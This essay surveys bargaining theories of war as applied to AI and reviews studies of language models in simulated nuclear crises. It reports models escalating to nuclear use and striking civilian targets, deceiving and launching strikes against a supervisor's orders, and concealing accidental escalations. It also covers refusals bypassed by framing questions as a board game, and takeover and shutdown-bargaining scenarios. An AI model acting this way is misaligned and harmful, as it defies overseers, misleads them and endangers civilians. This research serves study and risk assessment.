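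Powell adds that the cost of deterrence can lead to war, even when neither side has secrets and the balance of power isn't changing. A state has to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and it may decide that eliminating the threat once would be cheaper. An AI arms race could make war more tempting if each side had to replace its systems every year just to keep up.

### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

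The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the same model to a conflict in which AI systems are one party. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as people, since much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He does not assume that the AI systems would form a state, because most modern wars are civil wars and AI systems could fight inside existing countries.

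He accepts that a peaceful bargain would normally be better for both parties, but expects them to have unusual trouble finding one. One reason is that nobody can easily estimate who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of victory. The parties would have no earlier war to learn from, and they might fight over data and networks more than land. Engineers also cannot read a system's plans from its code, because the plans emerge from training. The system may then behave differently outside the conditions they tested.

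Goldstein admits that this uncertainty does not by itself produce disagreement, since humans and AI systems could both be unsure and still agree that the odds were about even. He expects them to disagree because they may analyse evidence differently, and because people who think of AI as a mere tool may put their own chance of victory close to 100 per cent. Both sides would also have the usual reasons to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side has little evidence to check it against.

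He also worries that shifts in power could undermine a settlement. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly, perhaps partly because tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. Systems that help to design their successors could improve faster still. If people expect AI to be much stronger in a few years, they cannot rely on a bargain it makes today. The two most obvious subjects for a bargain are whether an AI system may improve itself and whether people may switch it off, but an agreement on either would change the balance of power it was supposed to reflect.

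His other concern is how far a war would spread. He compares the choice between limited and total war to a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. Each side would therefore hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations around *focal points*, conspicuous limits that both can recognise without negotiating, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

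These limits tend to work when they protect something on both sides. An AI opponent might have no civilians or cities of its own, so people could not offer to spare them in return for the same restraint. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill people. It might not see nuclear and biological weapons as a separate category. Goldstein fears that a war without such shared limits would become total.

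Given this diagnosis, he suggests that governments could invest in measuring military capabilities and in understanding how AI systems reason, limit how fast the systems improve, and restrict their ability to improve one another. He also suggests including AI systems in democratic institutions and giving them property rights, so that they would have something to lose by disrupting trade. Finally, he suggests giving AI a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, whose borders could serve as a focal point.

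This is a careful argument about systems that do not yet exist in the form he describes. It depends most on the assumption that AI systems would identify with one another and act together against people, but they might be as divided as people are. The remedies are also in some tension, because giving AI systems property, a state and political rights so that they have more to lose would also give them more power. The points about measurement and sudden improvement apply even if AI is not a party to the war, since two human governments that rely on AI weapons could misjudge each other for the same reasons.

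### A race for superintelligence

Delaney's argument for a preventive attack is that a country with superintelligence could break any promise it had made, which is a commitment problem between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the contractor Scale AI, makes a similar case. They expect that a state that alone had superintelligence could gain weapons that overturn nuclear deterrence, for instance by revealing where submarines are hiding. A rival would feel threatened whether or not the project succeeded, because the leading state might dominate everyone if it kept control of its system and might endanger everyone if it lost control.

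Early in the nuclear age, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it could rise. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these cases show that the motive for preventive attack is real but that states can resist it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this danger could produce a stable stand-off, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying and covertly interfering with model training, move on to open cyber attacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Burying a data centre would take several extra years and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. States would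 therefore know that a bid for dominance was likely to fail.

The two-year example shows why this might work. If A can reliably sabotage B's new weapon, A's chance of winning stays at 80 per cent next year, and B gains no new strength with which to break the agreement. The threat of sabotage then leads both sides to keep a deal that gives A a share of 80 each year, even though nobody could have enforced a promise to keep it.

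However, the comparison with nuclear deterrence has serious weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence about software whether a training project had become intolerable. It might act too late, or attack a harmless project for fear of being late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise part of this problem and want governments to agree on what each step of sabotage would mean and how to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Without such agreements, the stand-off they describe could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. A state that bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be relying on that country to treat the attack as limited, and would almost certainly be breaking international law.

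*The Manhattan Trap* discusses a ban on superintelligence, which fits the bargaining model at least as well as this stand-off does. Fearon observes that a rising state can have a reason to give up some of its new strength if doing so saves it from attack. The leading country might accept limits on its own computing power, provided its rivals could verify them and accepted similar ones.

The strength of the motive for a preventive war depends on how much damage the war would do and how long the winner's advantage would last, and nobody knows either. In the two-year example, A prefers peace if fighting would do more than 20 in damage to each side, and a war between nuclear powers could do far more than that. If 100 were at stake in each of ten years, and A's chance of winning fell from 80 to 20 per cent after the first year and stayed there, A would prefer peace only if the damage to each side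 exceeded 260. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent domination will therefore take preventive war more seriously than those who expect rivals to catch up within a year or two.

### What AI could do for peace

AI could also help states find settlements, most simply by improving their estimates. In the example where A's estimate was 85 per cent and B's was 60, an analysis that both sides trusted could bring the estimates close enough for a deal. Shared simulations of a conflict, using data from both governments, might do this even in peacetime. But the benefit depends on sharing, since that dispute arose because A had a new system and B did not know whether to believe it.

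Accurate information can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain's policy towards Hitler. Britain made concessions in the 1930s partly because it did not know how much he wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it learned that his aims went beyond anything it could accept. An AI system that had assessed German intentions correctly in 1937 might have brought the war forward instead of preventing it, though an earlier war might have been less terrible.

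Verification looks more promising because it addresses the reason states hide information. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe AI inspectors that would examine code and commands inside a rival's data centre and report only whether the facility was keeping to agreed limits. A human inspector, by contrast, might remember or leak secrets. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

In principle, a similar inspector could examine a state's war plans and report only its chance of winning. With such an inspector, Japan could have shown Russia that it was stronger than it looked without revealing how it meant to attack. But both governments would have to trust the program, and each would have a strong reason to tamper with it or feed it false plans. Checking how many chips a data centre uses is a much easier task and a more sensible place to start.

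Faster communication would help where states commit themselves before they learn what the other side has done. Baliga and Sjöström borrow Schelling's example of two people who bargain by post and commit to incompatible terms because each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives. They also describe how Britain and France sent expeditions into the Ohio valley in the 1750s to strengthen their claims. Local commanders clashed, and the two countries went to war although neither government had wanted it. Instant translation and a permanent link between headquarters could shorten the delay before each side learns of the other's actions. AI could also search a long list of issues for trades that tired negotiators would miss, such as fishing rights in exchange for a border change.

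Speed is useful only if it leaves leaders more time to think. Goldstein notes that AI may force people to decide faster, and that errors increase with speed. Better communication also will not make a bluff believable or give a stronger state a reason to keep an old promise.

### When a recommendation of war follows

Suppose A holds 40 of the disputed 100 today and war is worth 50 to it. A planner that compares a strike with leaving things as they are will rank the strike first. The comparison is correct, but it leaves out every settlement between 50 and 70, all better for A than war. It shows that A has grounds to ask for more territory, but not whether B would give it up. A planner that cannot estimate how B would respond to an offer will make this mistake however accurately it predicts the fighting.

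War is A's best choice in the information example only if A's estimate is right and B will not believe it. In that case, fighting gets A 75 on average, while B would have offered at most 70. If A's true chance of winning was 60 per cent, A has turned down 70 for a war worth 50. A recommendation to fight is therefore only as good as the forecast of victory behind it, and AI would make that forecast the hardest number for the other side to check.

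Better forecasts do not solve a commitment problem, because both sides already agree about the present and the future. War remains A's best choice as long as nobody can limit B's growth or enforce a promise. The model does not justify war in the same way for a system that maximises A's lead over B. War is as good as peace by that system's measure, but A's people would be better off with a share of 60 than with a war worth 50. They have no reason to accept a recommendation to fight unless they would be willing to give up 10 to hurt B.

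Fearon's model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. He stresses that this is an important omission, because leaders can gain from wars whose costs fall on other people. If A's president bore none of the cost and valued the political benefits of fighting at 15, he would demand at least 75, and B's best offer of 70 would not satisfy him. An AI adviser that faithfully served the president's interests would then recommend war, even if it understood that a settlement was better for the country.

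## What AI models have done in simulated crises

The bargaining model shows what a capable strategist should recommend, but existing AI systems may recommend something else. Researchers have tested this by putting language models into simulated crises and recording their choices. The models escalated in most of these experiments, and some used nuclear weapons. But the rate of nuclear use ranged from almost zero to 100%, even for the same model, so the results depend at least as much on the test's design as on the model.

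### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries, each with its own identity and history. Each game lasted 14 simulated days and began in a neutral setting, after an invasion or after a cyber attack. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model worked out the consequences. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in these games all the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern.

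*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare but appeared in most of the models. Rare violent actions may be worse than steady aggression for a government that relies on such a system, because a short trial could easily miss them.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

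Later researchers found the same problem in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. The models deceived others and took catastrophic actions without instruction, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This last finding applies mainly to systems that can act, since a system that only gives advice cannot launch a strike.

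Other researchers used a benchmark of short questions about 400 foreign-policy scenarios instead of a long game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this benchmark. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while State Beta had the larger army and a leader the prompt described as unpredictable. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

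On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose both a public *signal* of what it intended to do and an actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and cities. The models were given descriptions of the steps but not the numerical values that Payne used to rank them. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and only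 the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
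| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two accidents) |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure probably overstates how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because it counts every step from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those higher steps are only threats against cities. Claude justified one such threat by saying that it stayed below actual nuclear use.

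All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it expected an attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other. Claude never reached it in 14 appearances, but that is weak evidence of a firm limit. Even if the appearances were independent, a model with a 19 per cent chance of starting all-out war in each one would have a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 14.

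### Deadlines, concessions and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

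Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a stage in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. If he is right, this training raised the threshold for escalation but did not rule escalation out. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the model was told that it faced annihilation or the overthrow of its government, which might push a player towards nuclear weapons even without a deadline.

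His most quoted finding, that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, is only partly right. None of the models used any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly, and none gave the other side anything it had not held at the start. But they chose to return all forces to their starting positions 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves, and most people would call that a withdrawal.

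Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness their accidents had given them. This weakens Deeks's hope that the victim of an accidental attack would hold back, because a silent attacker gives the victim little reason to believe the attack was an accident.

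The games also produced the problems of bluffing and misjudgement that Fearon described. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear weapons come in, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Near the end of a game, Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs and was destroyed. Opponents stepped back after only 27 per cent of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

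### How far the rules explain the result

On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory and could gain nothing in return. The fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and ruined cities did not affect the score. This resembles the case in the previous section where each side cares only about its lead and the range of settlements disappears.

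One 12-turn game shows how strong the incentive was. Claude led by almost four points on turn 11, but GPT-5.2 then escalated to a threat against cities and won outright.

Another rule gave players a reason to be the first to use a nuclear weapon. A threat against cities earned its full territorial value only if one side had already used a nuclear weapon, and otherwise it counted as a much lower step. Payne meant this to make empty threats less effective. The scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. One told the players that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations".

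A human who wanted to win would also have escalated under these rules, so the 95 per cent figure is poor evidence that language models generally prefer nuclear war. But the rules did not force the outcome. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about the loyalty of allies, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Claude's game against itself, in a different scenario, turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Yet Claude began the scenario about an imminent attack by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it judged the intelligence too uncertain to act on. The models behaved differently under the same rules, and those differences are more reliable findings than the 95 per cent figure.

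### A free nuclear strike

Language models might account for the harms of war that a planner's objective leaves out. Touchent (2026) tested almost exactly this idea in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*

In Touchent's game, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds of rising tension have already taken place, and the model advises the nuclear-armed country on the tenth and last. A nuclear launch eliminates the opponent, wins at once and cannot bring retaliation. In the prompt, the country's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics. He ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

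In the most revealing scenario, the advised country holds 55 per cent of the resource, its rival holds 10 per cent, and victory is certain without a strike. In the English-language runs, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched a strike every time. Gemini 3 Flash launched in 79 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in this scenario, but it did in 90 per cent of runs when its side would otherwise have lost.

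Most of these models did not consider the harm that had been left out. Sonnet sometimes did. It launched in one of 13 runs when its reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians", compared with 11 of 17 when it contained none. Touchent points out that this does not prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because a model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in this scenario when the prompt was in Japanese. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero, and Gemini's fell from 53 to 13 per cent. A flawed translation could have caused the drop, so Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent attributes the difference to the many everyday Japanese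 words associated with the memory of the atomic bombings. That is plausible but untested, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

Adding an instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though the prompt was already in English. The instruction had no strategic content, so a contractor could make a similar change to an AI adviser's standing instructions without suspecting that it affected nuclear advice.

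Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. His figures therefore show how the models play a game in which a nuclear strike, unlike a real one, has no consequences.

### Advice to real states

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI asked AI models for advice in a more sober format. Scale AI sells planning software to the US military, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the researchers published their scenarios, prompts and responses for others to check. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios based on scholarship about past crises. Of these, 76 concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop it. The researchers placed different real countries in the role of decision-maker, added sentences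 that raised the pressure, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of responses. The lowest rate was for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and the highest was for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

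The models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time, with a low of 25 per cent for DeepSeek and a high of 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model picks a nuclear option one time in five for a certain crisis, an official who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that advice, while a staff that asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The official and the staff might therefore form very different views of the same model.

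A consistent model can still act without restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose "no escalation" most often, in 58 per cent of responses, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent.

The models' choices differed greatly depending on which country they advised. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear powers. In the earlier benchmark of 400 scenarios, models were most aggressive as the United States. The two results are compatible because that benchmark counted many kinds of escalation and this one counts only nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias, because some may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models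 that advised China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Extra pressure had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models.

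A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Almost every response, from every model, advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Strikes on civilians

Most evaluations of military language models measure tactical success (*WARBENCH*, 2026), so a model could score well by maximising enemy casualties or captured territory even if it broke the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured whom the models chose to attack. Drinkall adapted the design and code of Rivera and colleagues to an air war between six invented countries. In each game, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, with three actions per country per turn. He ran 30 games each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5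 and Llama 3.1.

The options included strikes on five plainly civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city and a commercial airport. Llama chose at least one of these in 66.7 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 per cent. A deliberate attack on such a target breaks the rule of distinction, and military advantage cannot justify it.

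The strikes behind these percentages were a small share of all possible actions. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions in a game. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per game, or about 1.4 per cent of that total, and Gemini averaged 0.90, or about 0.4 per cent. A commander would still want to know that an adviser recommends bombing a refugee camp even once in several hundred suggestions. The models struck targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, much more often, about 15 to 17 times per game. Such attacks can be lawful if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

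The harm grew as the games went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on real strikes, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that asks a model one question at a time would not have shown this increase.

The study's main limitation is that half of the 30 options available to the models were strikes, which the author concedes may have encouraged aggression. The death tolls are also rough, since each is based on only three historical cases. They are useful for comparing the models but do not predict how many people a real system would kill.

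### Why the studies seem to disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so it offers an unusually clear comparison.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power against a rival | Level of tactical nuclear use reached in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, with victory for whoever is ahead at the end | Reached in 8 of 8 |
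| Touchent, in English | Advise on a strike that wins at once and costs nothing | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state, with no score to win | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

The rows differ most in what counts as success. Both games had to have a winner, and Touchent's prompt told the model to win. Jensen and colleagues described a situation and asked for a recommendation, with no score to maximize. GPT-5.2 seems to have followed each task as written. If a ministry told it to beat an adversary, its advice would probably resemble its play in the games more than its answers on the benchmark.

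Role-play also differs from advice because a model that plays a leader may act out the character in the prompt. Gemini's explanations in Payne's game often described its erratic moves as a deliberate use of its reputation for unpredictability, but the prompt for State Beta had already called that state's leader unpredictable. Payne replies that every model played both states and kept its own style in each. This shows that the profile did not fully determine the models' behavior, though it may still have exaggerated their existing habits.

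Fixed menus of options distort the results in either direction. A model is more likely to choose a strike if most of the options are strikes, and it can't choose a sensible compromise if the menu doesn't include one. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions and letting the model write its own recommendation. The models took that option in 12 of 64 escalation responses. In arms control they took it in 14 of 24, and all 14 times they proposed conditional cooperation. This result is small, but it bears on the bargaining argument more directly than any of the nuclear games do, because those games offered no deal that both sides could prefer to fighting.

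The remaining disagreement comes from which countries are used and how the prompt is worded. With real countries, a model can draw on what it has absorbed about their history and doctrine, which it can't do with invented ones. Wording is harder to allow for because its effect varies widely. In one study, a sentence about national survival changed the nuclear share by at most 8 points, while in another, an instruction about the language of reasoning changed a launch rate by 53 points.

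### How people compare

Of these experiments, only the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues put people in the same situation as the models. Its finding, as Touchent quotes it, is that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Payne states this more strongly, writing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the human participants. The game did not include nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether experts would have used them less than the models.

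History is an imperfect comparison for the nuclear games. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders were not playing for points, and people may behave differently in a game than in office. Drinkall cites a hypothesis from the wargaming scholar Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games tend to produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences from the players. If that is right, human players would share some of the models' aggression. The historical record may also make people look more restrained than they are, as Payne notes, because we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear war.

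A fair test would give human experts the same games and questions as the models. Jensen and colleagues did not do this because, they said, experts disagree so sharply that the study would have needed a great many of them. Without that comparison, their benchmark can rank the models against one another, but it cannot show that an answer is too aggressive or that 43 per cent agreement is worse than human advisers would manage.

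### From the laboratory to a ministry

Before a government used one of these models, a contractor would add instructions, documents and tools, and perhaps train it further on military material. Jensen and colleagues warn that the adapted model may behave differently from the original and needs its own tests. Drinkall thinks it is plausible that bad tendencies would survive the retraining, because engineers find it hard to make a model unlearn what it has learned. These studies all used off-the-shelf models, so neither view is backed by evidence from a military system.

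Each result's relevance also depends on what the system is allowed to do. The games by Payne and Drinkall are most relevant to a system that acts for a state, such as automated self-defence run by a language model. They show that small choices can build up over many turns, and that models may not mention an accident that a human officer would rush to explain. They are less relevant to a system that only advises, because a minister can refuse its suggestions.

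The multiple-choice benchmark is the closest match for advisers, because military staffs do present a short list of options. Its finding that answers change from one run to the next is probably the most likely to carry over, since it does not depend on a view of which answer was right. But the benchmark leaves out everything that happens after the first answer, when an official asks for alternatives, disputes a premise or wants more information. Touchent's experiment is useful mainly as a warning about testing, because an evaluator who found Sonnet restrained in Japanese would have learned very little about how it behaves in English.

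All the tested models are older than the leading ones of autumn 2026. Drinkall's models date from 2024 and 2025, and even the benchmark published in August 2026 used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may be more or less restrained, and there is little evidence to suggest which. The 2025 study of 12 models found that better reasoning did not reduce the danger. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always struck when it was about to lose, but never struck a rival it had already beaten.

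## Whether human control removes the danger to human survival

A language model that recommends a nuclear strike in a laboratory harms nobody. Such advice threatens human survival only if a government acts on it and the resulting war grows large enough. Governments usually answer this worry by promising that a human will make the final decision. How much that promise reduces the danger depends on how the catastrophe would come about.

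An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke use a lower threshold, *global catastrophic risk*, which they set at one million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. A war could pass that threshold and still leave more than 99.9 per cent of people alive.

### A false warning or bad advice

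In the simplest case, AI gives a leader wrong information about a nuclear attack. Satellites detect a flash, software classifies it as a missile launch, and another program combines that classification with reports of troop movements to estimate the chance that an attack has begun. Staff officers condense the estimate into a briefing with a few options. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, so the president may have only minutes to choose. If the warning is false and he orders a launch in response, he starts a nuclear war.

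AI could help cause a nuclear war even if humans keep control of the missiles. Erskine and Miller believe that combining AI with nuclear weapons raises the most immediate existential concerns of any use of AI. Maas and colleagues add that the fault that leads to war could lie outside the warning system, for instance in software that runs the electricity grid or gives staff access to intelligence. A third country might also forge evidence of an attack, or hack a nuclear power's command system, to provoke a conflict between two others, which strategists call *catalytic escalation*.

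A correct warning can also lead to disaster if the advice that follows is bad. In the CSIS benchmark, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear one in the next.

### Machines that respond to machines

Automated systems can also start a fight that no one ordered, as Deeks's underwater vehicles did. Suppose each side's system responds within ten seconds, and an officer needs five minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt. The systems will have made 30 moves by then. If some of those moves hit a radar or a submarine that also serves the nuclear forces, the other side may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

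Speed is only part of the problem. Erskine and Miller point out that states predict each other's behaviour by assuming that people are in charge, with human fears, restraint and customs of signalling. A captain who fires a warning shot expects another captain to recognise it as a warning. An automated system may treat the shot as an attack, and the state that fired it may then misread the system's response as a deliberate decision by a hostile government.

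A clash between drones would come nowhere near causing human extinction unless it spread to nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe by themselves. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that small drones designed to kill people might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. At the same rate, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, which a large state could afford.

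Maas and colleagues doubt that states could obtain so many drones. They cite a 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That forecast proved far too low. Russia and Ukraine have since built small attack drones by the million, although most still need a pilot. Their other argument, that states that want to kill on this scale already have nuclear weapons, is stronger. Turchin, who takes drone swarms more seriously than most, also thinks they are unlikely ever to become an existential risk.

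### Nuclear forces that look exposed

A nuclear power deters attack as long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Many states therefore hide missiles on submarines or move them on trucks. AI could make the submarines easier to find by picking out faint traces in ocean sensor data, and the trucks easier to find by searching satellite images continuously.

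Suppose a state has six missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The rival would destroy all six less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, the rival would destroy all six 53 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it would do so 94 per cent of the time. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities, so the search would have to be almost perfect before a first strike looked safe.

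Erskine and Miller accept that AI is unlikely to make nuclear forces that vulnerable in the foreseeable future, but they worry more about what leaders believe. The state with the submarines does not know whether its rival's chance of success is 50 or 99 per cent, and in a crisis it may fire its missiles because it fears losing them. Maas and colleagues describe a similar danger from drones that loiter near nuclear bases. A state may send them only to watch, but the defender could take them for scouts ahead of a strike.

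Even without a false alarm or a program that acts by itself, a president could understand the intelligence perfectly, consult widely, and still decide that waiting was riskier than attacking. Keeping a human in the loop does not reduce this danger, because the human has a reason to strike first.

### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

All three dangers could become existential only through nuclear war. Maas and colleagues recount that American planners in 1955 expected their attack to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. By 1962, the plan would have killed an estimated 285 million in the Soviet and Chinese blocs. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning, later described projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including people in neutral and allied countries killed by fallout.

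Those projections left out effects on the climate. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other scientists publicised the theory of *nuclear winter*, that burning cities would lift soot into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. Climate scientists have since estimated that even 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas could do this on a smaller scale. They estimated that American and Chinese harvests of maize and wheat would fall by about 20 to 40 per cent in the first five years, and that up to two billion people could be at risk of starvation. Other researchers dispute these models, which nobody can test against a real case.

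Even the worst of these figures falls well short of extinction. Some analysts expect that humanity would survive a war that killed more than 90 per cent of people, or even more than 99.99 per cent. If 99.99 per cent of today's population died, about 800,000 people would be left, scattered around the world. Others answer that the survivors might dwindle over generations, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. A large nuclear war would certainly be a global catastrophe and might be an existential one, but whether it would end humanity is the least certain part of the argument.

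### A war fought with, or by, a superintelligence

Carayannis and Draper fear wars in which a superintelligence seeks domination, either for a state or for itself. If a state used one to disarm its rivals quickly, relatively few people might die, but permanent domination by one regime could still fall within the definition of existential risk.

To cause human extinction, an AI system acting for itself would need to acquire weapons, factories or people willing to work for it, defeat anyone who resisted, and then continue attacking the survivors. In a nuclear war, both governments would eventually stop firing and survivors could begin to recover, but a hostile superintelligence might have a reason to prevent any recovery. This danger is therefore more directly relevant to extinction than the others. However, each step depends on a system that nobody has built, and the argument that such a system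 would want to fight is much weaker than the argument that it could.

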